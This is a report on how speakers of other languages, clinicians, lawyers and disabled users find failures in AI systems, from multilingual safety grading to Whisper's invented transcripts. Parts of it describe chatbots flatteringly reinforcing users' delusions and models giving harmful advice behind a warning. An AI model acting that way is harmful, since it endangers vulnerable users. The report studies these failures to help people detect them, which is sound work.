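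Vij and colleagues found that the grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the response began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the grader accepted it because of the warning. A developer that relied on such a grader would overestimate its model's safety.

The exercise had few reviewers for most languages, and its results come from a single run. Both models date from 2024, so the lag may be smaller in newer ones. The finding about graders matters more for later research, because developers and researchers still use language models to judge most responses.

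### How little of the research looks beyond English

Yong and colleagues examined nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned safety in their abstracts. They chose papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics because they expected a wider variety of languages there than at other AI conferences. After they removed irrelevant papers, 118 papers from 2024 covered only English, and 35 covered at least one other language. In 2020, the numbers were 6 and 1.

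The researchers describe this as a widening gap. It did widen in the number of papers, but the share that covered languages other than English was about the same in 2024 as in 2023, at just under a quarter. Papers on English outnumbered those on Chinese, the second most studied language, by almost ten to one. Smaller languages usually appeared only as part of a large comparison. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A study on that scale can produce a score for Afrikaans, but it leaves little room to examine what Afrikaans speakers would consider harmful.

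About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. A developer or journalist reading one could easily assume that its results applied to everyone.

### How findings reach developers

Developers often publish a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with system cards. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the cards described safety training and red teaming in several languages. These figures predate the models of 2026.

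An average over many languages can also hide a failure in one of them. When Yong and colleagues recalculated the results of an earlier study, they found that Vicuna, an early open model, had an average safety score of 69 out of 100 across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. Overall usage statistics can hide such failures too, because speakers of a small language make up a tiny share of users. Publishing the score for each language would let Bengali speakers see the problem and compare it with their own experience.

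Speakers who find a flaw have to explain it to someone who may not know their language. Inuwa-Dutse tested gpt-oss-20b under the rules of the red-teaming challenge that OpenAI opened in August 2025. He presented the questions and responses in Hausa with comments in English, and used his survey to support his point about the poisons. Few ordinary users would do that much work to make a complaint, and some could not write the English part. He does not mention a reply from OpenAI, but he published only a couple of months after the challenge opened.

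GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, scored far better than gpt-oss-20b in AfriGuard. The improvement cannot be credited to Inuwa-Dutse's report, because the two models are very different and OpenAI had many other reasons to improve its handling of African languages.

Researchers can make a finding easier to use by turning it into a test that developers can run on each new model. Faruna wrote his test for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and prepared it for the institute's public collection of tests. AfriGuard's prompts are public too. Many of its authors belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, and one works at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI developer. Google's charitable arm helped pay for the project, which found a gap in Google's Gemini. The companies have a good chance of hearing about the results through these connections,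 but the connections don't oblige them to act.

Speakers can improve open models themselves without waiting for the developer. Azime and colleagues further trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small model from Cohere, on their own examples. Its score for recognising unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%.

The report on the joint testing exercise addresses its lessons to developers in general. It names the two models but does not show which results came from which, so readers cannot check whether Google or Mistral has since fixed the weaknesses that the reviewers found.

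### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Refusal tests miss flaws in how a model handles harmless text, and some of these flaws are visible only to people who read a particular language or compare answers in two. According to Fortune (2026), researchers asked several models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% of the time for Claude Opus.

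Chinese speakers noticed a different flaw soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, such as a word or part of a word, and OpenAI had built a new vocabulary of 200,000 tokens for this model. Because OpenAI had made the vocabulary public, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, was able to look up the 100 longest Chinese tokens the day after the release. He posted the list on GitHub. Only three of the tokens were phrases that people would use in everyday conversation, according to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). The rest came from gambling and pornography.

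The phrases entered the vocabulary because of how developers build it. A program starts with very small pieces of text, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample, and joins them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it appears very often in the sample, and spam websites repeat the same phrases many times. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found one gambling phrase 67 times on a single Chinese news page in a public collection of training text.

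A model may learn very little about what a spam token means, for instance if the developer removes spam from the training text but not from the sample used to build the vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain ordinary long Chinese tokens, it succeeded 88% of the time, but only 44% of the time with the spam tokens. It often could not even repeat the spam tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, which used OpenAI's previous vocabulary, repeated all of them correctly.

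Most users would never type these phrases, so the direct harm was probably small. But the phrases were a sign that OpenAI had not cleaned its Chinese text properly, which could have affected the model in other ways. Deedy Das, an investor who used to work on Google Search, told MIT Technology Review that this kind of spam was a known problem and not hard to filter. He had checked the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens and found nothing similar.

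The flaw became widely known. Someone reported the strange outputs on OpenAI's public issue page for its token software, and in June *Problematic Tokens* (2024) listed examples of gambling and adult phrases. Public registers also recorded the problem but classified it differently. The AI Incident Database lists it as an incident, based on one news article, under the title *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography*. The OECD classes a later article on polluted Chinese tokens as a hazard because the article reported no actual harm (*Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds*, 2025).

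OpenAI did not answer MIT Technology Review's questions before the article came out. On August 26, 2025, more than 15 months after Cai posted his list, Zhang and colleagues found the same vocabulary in GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models. GPT-4.1, released in between, could explain only 46% of the spam tokens. OpenAI may well have known about the problem and decided to leave it. Filtering the sample beforehand would have been fairly easy, but a trained model depends on its vocabulary, so replacing it would take a lot of retraining to remove phrases that few people use.

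## Doctors, lawyers and other specialists

Some failures occur in fluent English, but readers without professional training still miss them. An invented court case can have a believable name and date, and only someone who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist. But looking up the cases won't catch every mistake. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that AI can also produce arguments that harm the client they are meant to help. Such an argument may cite only real cases and could persuade a reader without legal training.

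Other answers are harmless to most people but dangerous to a few. Advice on cutting calories is ordinary for someone who wants to lose weight, but it can worsen an eating disorder. A warm, encouraging reply usually seems good unless the reader realises that the user is becoming delusional. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the users only hinted at, which an untrained tester would probably also miss.

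### Why developers seldom see what specialists find

People who believe a delusion are unlikely to complain that a chatbot agreed with them. Relatives and doctors are more likely to notice the problem, and doctors usually write it down in medical records, which AI developers can't read.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or an eating disorder, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The study doesn't prove that chatbots caused the harm. It also can't show how common such harm is, because a patient's notes mention a chatbot only if the subject came up and staff thought it worth recording.

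Doctors can also publish a case report, but they need the patient's consent and the process is slow. The 2026 scoping review found only seven articles on "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Six were conceptual, and the seventh was the experiment with simulated users. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report from June 2026, says it is one of the first to share what the chatbot wrote, which a developer needs to reproduce the failure.

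Lawyers' findings are easier to find because many court decisions are public. But a judge who discovers an invented citation wants to know whether the lawyer checked it, and has little reason to ask which version of a model produced it.

### Psychiatrists and delusions

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor of psychiatry at Aarhus University, tried ChatGPT soon after its release and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. He raised this concern in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to PsyPost, he argued that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this contradiction could trigger psychosis in vulnerable people, especially if the chatbot confirmed their far-fetched ideas. He gave hypothetical examples, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot.

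The editorial was a prediction, since there were no verified cases at the time. It urged clinicians to learn about the technology but contained no real conversation for OpenAI to examine. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, chatbot users and especially their relatives wrote to Østergaard over the next two years with accounts that supported his concern.

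Some OpenAI employees had worried about vulnerable users even earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. One, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, had tested the company's technology around 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Her concern arose from Replika, an app that used OpenAI's model to create chatbot friends. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

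In March 2025 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders received many odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. That same month a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about her son's "delusional breakdown", as *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* recounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

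OpenAI could have looked for such conversations itself, but its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. Withdrawing the sycophantic April update did not solve the problem either, because it restored a March version that Altman also considered too flattering.

*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* received Østergaard's second editorial on the subject, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*, on July 24, 2025, and accepted it two days later.

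On August 4, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" in some instances, which it called rare. Landymore, a journalist at Futurism, noted that the company had answered reports of AI psychosis with the same stock reply for more than a month. A contributor to Psychiatric Times (2025) called the admission surprising and encouraging, but remained sceptical of the company's sincerity.

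Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, a teenager from California, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. On August 26, the company then acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner than planned.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of the scale of the problem in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The article also reported the results of an update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model.

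| Area | Users showing possible signs each week | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated test score, August GPT-5 | Automated test score, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

About 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure harm from the chatbot. It could also understate how many people are at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, are the most vulnerable to constant validation.

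The test scores don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make the model fail. OpenAI also wrote the definitions of a good response itself. Psychiatrists outside OpenAI, at Stanford, also found an improvement, and judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving suitable advice. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

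OpenAI worked on that weakness in 2026 with "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time. At first they covered self-harm and harm to others. The company described the general problem as a difficult, long-term challenge.

Østergaard's warning appears to have had little direct influence on these events. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute OpenAI's change of course to a study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), problems with the April update, and what users reported online and by email. Psychiatrists had a clearer effect later, when OpenAI asked them to help write and judge ChatGPT's responses.

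### Lawyers and invented citations

In June 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalised two lawyers who had filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became a well-known example of AI hallucination, the production of false but plausible information.

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, was preparing to discuss hallucinations in legal filings with students and found little data on them. He started a public database of court decisions, which had 206 cases by that July (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

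Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a list kept by a British barrister, counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, so the two totals are not comparable. Neither list can include invented citations that nobody noticed.

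The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking their work more carefully after seeing colleagues punished, and he may not yet have found all the recent decisions. Still, more lawyers were using AI during the decline. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

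Charlotin thinks 2,334 cases is not very many. Nobody knows how many court filings involved AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from his count.

A developer would also have trouble using the database to fix a model. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October and counted 587 American cases involving a lawyer. Only 117 entries included the name of the AI tool. About 57 of these listed ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 listed Claude, and 30 to 40 listed a product sold to lawyers. The database has no column for the model version or what the lawyer typed, so even a developer whose product appears in it would have to ask the lawyer for those details. A lawyer facing punishment might not want to discuss them.

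In most cases, the person who made the mistake was not a lawyer. Vaquill AI counted 885 American cases in which people were representing themselves, often because they couldn't afford a lawyer. These people are less able than lawyers to spot an invented case and probably less likely to know that anyone would want it reported.

Developers have partly left the checking to users. OpenAI's website carried a small warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. Companies that sell legal research tools have gone further and built systems that retrieve real documents before answering. This helps, but Varun Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. In an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who had used one of these tools,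 Westlaw's CoCounsel, a US appeals court warned that even products from trusted legal companies still carry a risk of errors.

Court cases probably helped make hallucination notorious, but they were not the only reason models improved. Invented references are also a nuisance to scientists, journalists and students, so developers had many reasons to reduce them.

### Tessa and eating disorders

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, planned to close its telephone helpline in 2023 and promoted a chatbot called Tessa to people seeking help. Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, tried it, described its advice on Instagram and said that everything it suggested had contributed to her illness.

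The chatbot Tessa recommended eating 1,000 fewer calories a day and measuring body fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*. The psychologist Alexis Conason said this could make patients' symptoms worse. A tester who didn't know that the users had eating disorders might have taken it for normal diet advice.

NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's account. It deleted its statement after seeing evidence that she was right, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. It took Tessa offline on Tuesday, May 30, two days before the helpline was due to close. In its announcement, quoted in Fortune (2023), NEDA said the problem had come to its attention the night before. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the advice went against the organisation's "policies and core beliefs",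 according to The Washington Times (2023).

Gizmodo had also tested Tessa before it went offline and found that the chatbot did not respond properly to simple messages such as "I hate my body", which a helpline for eating disorders could expect to receive often.

Specialist researchers designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and Michigan Public (2023) blames its weight-loss advice on AI features added later. The researchers' expertise could not protect users from that change to the software. A developer that has doctors test a model before launch would similarly need to repeat the tests after each update.

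### How developers recruit specialists

Developers can consult specialists before they complain. OpenAI has a Global Physician Network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on the October 2025 update. They wrote ideal responses to difficult messages, rated different models' answers and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations.

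The project changed OpenAI's tests as well as GPT-5's responses. The company already tested how new models handled suicide and self-harm, and it added tests for emotional reliance and for other mental health emergencies to the standard set. These additions may matter more in the long run than the update itself, because a later model that handles such conversations badly will now get a low score before its release.

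OpenAI chooses the experts and mostly decides what to ask them. It describes a five-step process in which it defines a problem, begins to measure it, and only then has outside experts review its definitions. That order works well for a known problem, but a psychiatrist who had noticed a problem OpenAI hadn't thought of might never get the chance to raise it.

The clinicians also have no say over the rest of the product. Some users found GPT-5 cold after GPT-4o. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". That month the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

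Doctors also write benchmarks, which are tests that anyone can use to compare models. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. An AI model checks each answer against the criteria, so a developer can repeat the test on every new model without involving the doctors again. OpenAI reported HealthBench scores when it released GPT-5. Unlike the mental health tests from October, which are for OpenAI's internal use, HealthBench is public, so other companies can use it and outsiders can object to a criterion they think is wrong.

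Expert red teaming gives specialists more freedom, because they look for failures that the developer has not yet defined. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to try to make it fail. OpenAI used some of their findings to collect new training data, for example to make the model better at refusing requests for help with dangerous chemicals. Later that year it set up a standing network and invited experts to apply. OpenAI selects the members and decides which ones to call on for each project, and the work is often confidential.

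Red teamers sometimes reveal a problem through their own behaviour. When outside testers tried ChatGPT's new voice mode in 2024, they thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and at the end some told it "I'll miss you". The voice mode prompted OpenAI to work with MIT on its first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

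### Whether one expert's report is enough

Developers can reply that it is hard to generalise from a single expert's report. The conversation may be unusual, a change that protects one patient could make the model worse for everyone else, and other experts may disagree with the report. In OpenAI's October figures, clinicians judging whether a response was desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

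Rare problems are also difficult to measure. Suppose 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of the users who have such signs and 99% of those who don't. It will flag about 69 of the 70, but it will also flag about 999 of the others, so only about one in 15 flagged users will have the signs. A developer that relied on this detector would greatly overestimate the problem unless it corrected for the false alarms.

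The reply is weak in Tessa's case. The chatbot had one purpose, and its advice was dangerous to the people it was meant to help. One documented conversation was enough to justify switching it off, and NEDA's users lost much less than the public would lose if ChatGPT were withdrawn.

A single false citation is enough to show a developer that its model can invent cases, and anyone with access to court records can confirm that the cited case does not exist. More reports can help show whether the problem is getting better, but the best way to track that is to run the same legal questions on each new model.

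The reply fits psychiatry better, at least in 2023, when Østergaard had a hypothesis but no patients. By the spring of 2025 there were real cases, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how common they were. The company had the conversations needed to make an estimate but wasn't searching them for distress. Its safety team analysed a sample after GPT-5 came out in August, and OpenAI published the results in October. Such searches intrude on privacy, since they involve people's most personal conversations. But without them, a developer can't tell whether a psychiatrist's one patient is an exception or one of thousands.

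## Disabled users

Disabled people often use AI for something they can't do unaided, such as hearing speech or seeing a photograph. This makes its output harder for them to check than for doctors and lawyers, who can spot a model's mistakes because they know the subject. *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation of Whisper, quotes Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs Gallaudet University's Technology Access Program. He said that fabrications in captions are "hidden amongst all this other text".

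OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022. Anyone can download it, and other companies have built it into tools for captioning, call centres and medical note-taking. It transcribes most speech accurately but sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. The problem affects people with some speech impairments more than other speakers.

### Why Whisper invents sentences

Whisper's encoder turns sound into numbers, and its decoder uses them to write the transcript one token at a time. Each token depends on both the audio and the text so far. When someone speaks clearly, the audio mostly determines the next word. During a pause, the audio offers little guidance, so the decoder may carry on with whatever text is likely. In the original documentation, which Hugging Face's *Whisper* reproduces, OpenAI hypothesizes that this happens because the model tries to predict the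 next word and transcribe the audio at the same time.

The text Whisper invents often resembles the end of an online video. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes users who found that Whisper transcribed silence as a credit to a translator called Nancy Qunqar in Arabic, a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF in German, and a request to like and subscribe in Romanian. Subtitles often show such lines over music or silence, so Whisper probably learned to associate the two from its training data.

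Pauses can also cause repetition. In *Dialog before long pause gets repeated over and over again by Whisper*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user described saying "this is a test", waiting about two minutes and then saying "lorem ipsum". The transcript contained "This is a test" nine times and left out "lorem ipsum".

As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a piece of audio contains no speech, and by default discards the text if the estimate is above 60%. But Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* that the decoder produces both the text and the estimate, so the safeguard is not an independent check.

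These weaknesses matter for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by a brain injury, often a stroke. People with aphasia may know what they want to say but have trouble finding the words, so their speech tends to have longer pauses.

### What "Careless Whisper" measured

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper's transcripts of people with and without aphasia. The researchers used interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research collection in which people talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. They cut nearly 40 hours of English speech into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran every segment through OpenAI's online version of Whisper twice in April and May 2023.

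The researchers ran Whisper twice on each segment, which helped them find invented text because Whisper usually made up something different each time. When one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added egg wash. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more text than the person had spoken. The researchers then checked these by hand and confirmed that 187 contained invented text.

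| | Speakers with aphasia | Speakers without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Segments tested | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Segments with invented text | 92 (1.7%) | 95 (1.2%) |
| Average share of a segment without speech | 41% | 15% |
| Average segment | 15.5 seconds, 12 words | 7.8 seconds, 16 words |
| Segments that still had invented text in December 2023 | 9 of 92 | 3 of 95 |

Some segments were transcribed wrongly in both runs, so there were 312 faulty transcripts, or about 1.2% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

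The difference between the groups was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, gender, race and education. But the result depends on the unit. The segments from people with aphasia were about twice as long, so these speakers had fewer inventions per hour of recording (about 4 against 5.6) but nearly twice as many per thousand words spoken (1.4 against 0.8). The rate per word probably matters more to the speakers, since it measures how often Whisper adds something for the same number of words.

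Pauses seem to explain only part of the difference. According to the researchers' statistical model, the extra silence in aphasic speech would raise the odds of an invention by about 28%. Among segments with similar amounts of silence and word counts, aphasia was still associated with 44% higher odds, although that estimate is less certain. Unfinished sentences or unclear sounds might also contribute.

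Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the faulty transcripts to be harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, and 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions. Another 8% falsely suggested an authority, for example by thanking viewers or directing readers to a website. One transcript added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella. A reader would probably suspect that error more readily than a less dramatic one, such as "hyperactivated antibiotics", a medication that doesn't exist.

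Even if only about 1% of sentences contain an invention, most long transcripts can still have at least one. If each sentence has a 1.2% chance of an invention and the errors are independent, a transcript of 100 sentences has a 70% chance of containing at least one. This helps explain the experience of a University of Michigan researcher, who told Burke and Schellmann that he had found inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings.

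### A timeline of warnings and responses

OpenAI warned about the flaw from the start, so users did not have to convince the company that it existed. Users and outside researchers supplied details the warning lacked, such as when the model invented content, what it invented and whom this affected.

Some of the first reports appeared on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Whisper's code. One user's Norwegian recordings included a 50-minute lunch break. Whisper got stuck repeating an earlier sentence and did not recover when people began talking again. A maintainer replied that this was a limitation of how Whisper handled long recordings, and planned to document it more clearly.

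- September 2022: OpenAI released Whisper and cautioned that transcripts might include words nobody had spoken, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Open-Sources Whisper, a Multilingual Speech Recognition System*.
- About October 2022: The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, tested Whisper on Russian television news. It reported frequent repetition and hallucination and tried a setting that Whisper's creators had recommended. The GDELT Project found that this made the results consistent but replaced more than half of the broadcast with repeated text.
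- December 2022: OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), listed "complete hallucination" and repeat loops among the model's limitations.
- March 2023: GitHub users reported repeated text after an update, in *Several issues introduced in version 20230306 on audio with silences*. The maintainer jongwook, in *attempt to fix the repetition/hallucination issue identified in #1046*, added a possible remedy for a related complaint. By March 29, users were also exchanging advice on OpenAI's own forum, where anon10827405 (2023), in *How to avoid Hallucinations in Whisper transcriptions?*, thanked someone for suggesting a software library.
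- Late 2023: OpenAI updated Whisper in November. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 faulty segments in December, only 12 still produced inventions.
- February to June 2024: The researchers released "Careless Whisper" and presented it at a conference on fairness in computing.
- October 2024: The Associated Press published its investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated the researchers' findings, continually studied how to reduce hallucinations and used feedback when updating its models.
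- July 2025: Healy drew attention to the GitHub complaint about silence in Arabic. Commenters there said that this kind of error had been known for a while.

The large improvement in late 2023 came before the paper's release, so the publicity cannot have caused it. The complaints on GitHub may have helped. One of the November changes was a setting that lets users skip silences to reduce hallucinations.

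The early reports came mostly from people who were using Whisper in their own software. A programmer who finds a repeated sentence in a transcript can describe the bug without knowing that it happens more often to people with a particular disability. Someone had to compare groups of speakers to discover that. "Careless Whisper" acknowledges that none of its five authors has aphasia, and urges OpenAI to involve people who do in designing such systems.

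OpenAI's warning also had a limited effect on companies using the model. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but by October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla built on it. Nabla said it knew about the hallucinations, was working to reduce them and required clinicians to approve their notes. It also erased the original recordings, citing data safety, so doctors had only their memory to check the notes against. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can’t catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

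### Whether Whisper still invents text

Recent studies mostly test Whisper on recordings that contain no speech, so any text it produces is invented. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that large-v3, one of the largest versions, wrote text for 44% of clips in a collection of everyday sounds and 76% in a collection of city noises. Other researchers measured 87% on a different set, according to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). These rates are not comparable with the 1% in "Careless Whisper" because nearly all of its segments were of someone speaking.

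Outside researchers have found several ways to reduce the problem. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes further training that removed more than 80% of inventions on recordings without speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran, without retraining it, and lowered the rate for large-v3 from 87% to 27%.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used a similar method. They identified the internal activity that distinguished invented transcripts from correctly empty ones, and removed it whenever Whisper estimated at least a small chance that nobody was speaking. This cut the rate of invented transcripts on everyday sounds from 44% to 8%. But the adjusted model also rejected 0.4% to 10% of recordings of real speech, depending on the version of Whisper and the test.

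The researchers measured that drawback on people reading audiobooks, and it could be greater for people whose speech is quiet or halting. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) tested the unmodified Whisper large-v3 and found a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for others. The worst transcripts contained a lot of invented text or left out passages that Whisper had mistaken for silence. A developer that made the model quicker to reject uncertain speech could therefore reduce the invented text for people with aphasia but cause more of their speech to be left out.

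Testing a fix on the affected speakers can show whether it avoids this. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) presented a modified version of Whisper and tested it on the AphasiaBank recordings from "Careless Whisper". The new version produced no harmful inventions on the recordings that had caused trouble, but it repeated itself on ten of them. Its developers could remove the repetitions by deleting words that supposedly lasted less than a twentieth of a second.

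OpenAI now offers newer transcription models, and Real Python describes the company's online version of Whisper as a legacy product. Withdrawing that version would not remove copies people have already downloaded. In October 2024 Burke and Schellmann reported that people had downloaded one recent version of Whisper more than 4.2 million times in the previous month. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that developers have trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass on its errors, but *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that one such model, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

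Koenecke and colleagues had thought that the problem was specific to OpenAI. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI did not invent similar text for any of the 187 faulty segments. But the researchers had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its competitors. Newer systems from other companies can also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech rather than of OpenAI's model, found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for about 25% of noise recordings.

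### How blind people check descriptions they can't see

Blind people use phone apps to read post, identify products and describe their surroundings. If an app misreads a label, they can't check it by looking, as a sighted user could. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States about how they check such apps. Twenty-five were totally blind and one had low vision. Before the interview, each gave the researchers three examples of using such an app.

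Some participants tested an app on familiar objects before relying on it for anything important. A blind person who already knows what an object is can discover an error without seeing the photograph. Participants also used touch and other senses, selectively asked sighted people, and compared results from different apps or devices. They found that the apps handled complicated page layouts, some languages and objects from particular cultures poorly.

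*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that people also retake photographs from other angles or against different backgrounds. The study built on these habits by showing blind users how several AI descriptions of the same image differed, which made them more sceptical of the descriptions.

Koenecke and colleagues used the same principle when they ran each recording twice, and it has the same weakness here. Two apps can easily make the same mistake when they use the same model or similar training data, and their agreement then gives false reassurance. A disagreement shows that at least one description is wrong or incomplete, but not which one.

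An app could instead give a confidence rating with each answer. Alharbi and colleagues found that some participants thought these ratings would save time by letting them ignore doubtful results, while others expected the extra information to interrupt what they were doing. The ratings also help only if they tend to be lower for wrong answers.

The consequences of an error affect how much checking is worthwhile. Alharbi and colleagues review earlier research which found that blind people accepted low-risk mistakes when finding their way indoors, but not ones that could embarrass them, such as mislabelling a toilet door. A developer that counted every error equally would miss this distinction.

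All the interviewees used these apps at least once a week, so they were probably better at checking for errors than beginners. Someone who gave up on an app after a few bad experiences would not have qualified. The study shows which methods experienced users have developed, but not how many errors those methods miss.

### The Be My Eyes trial

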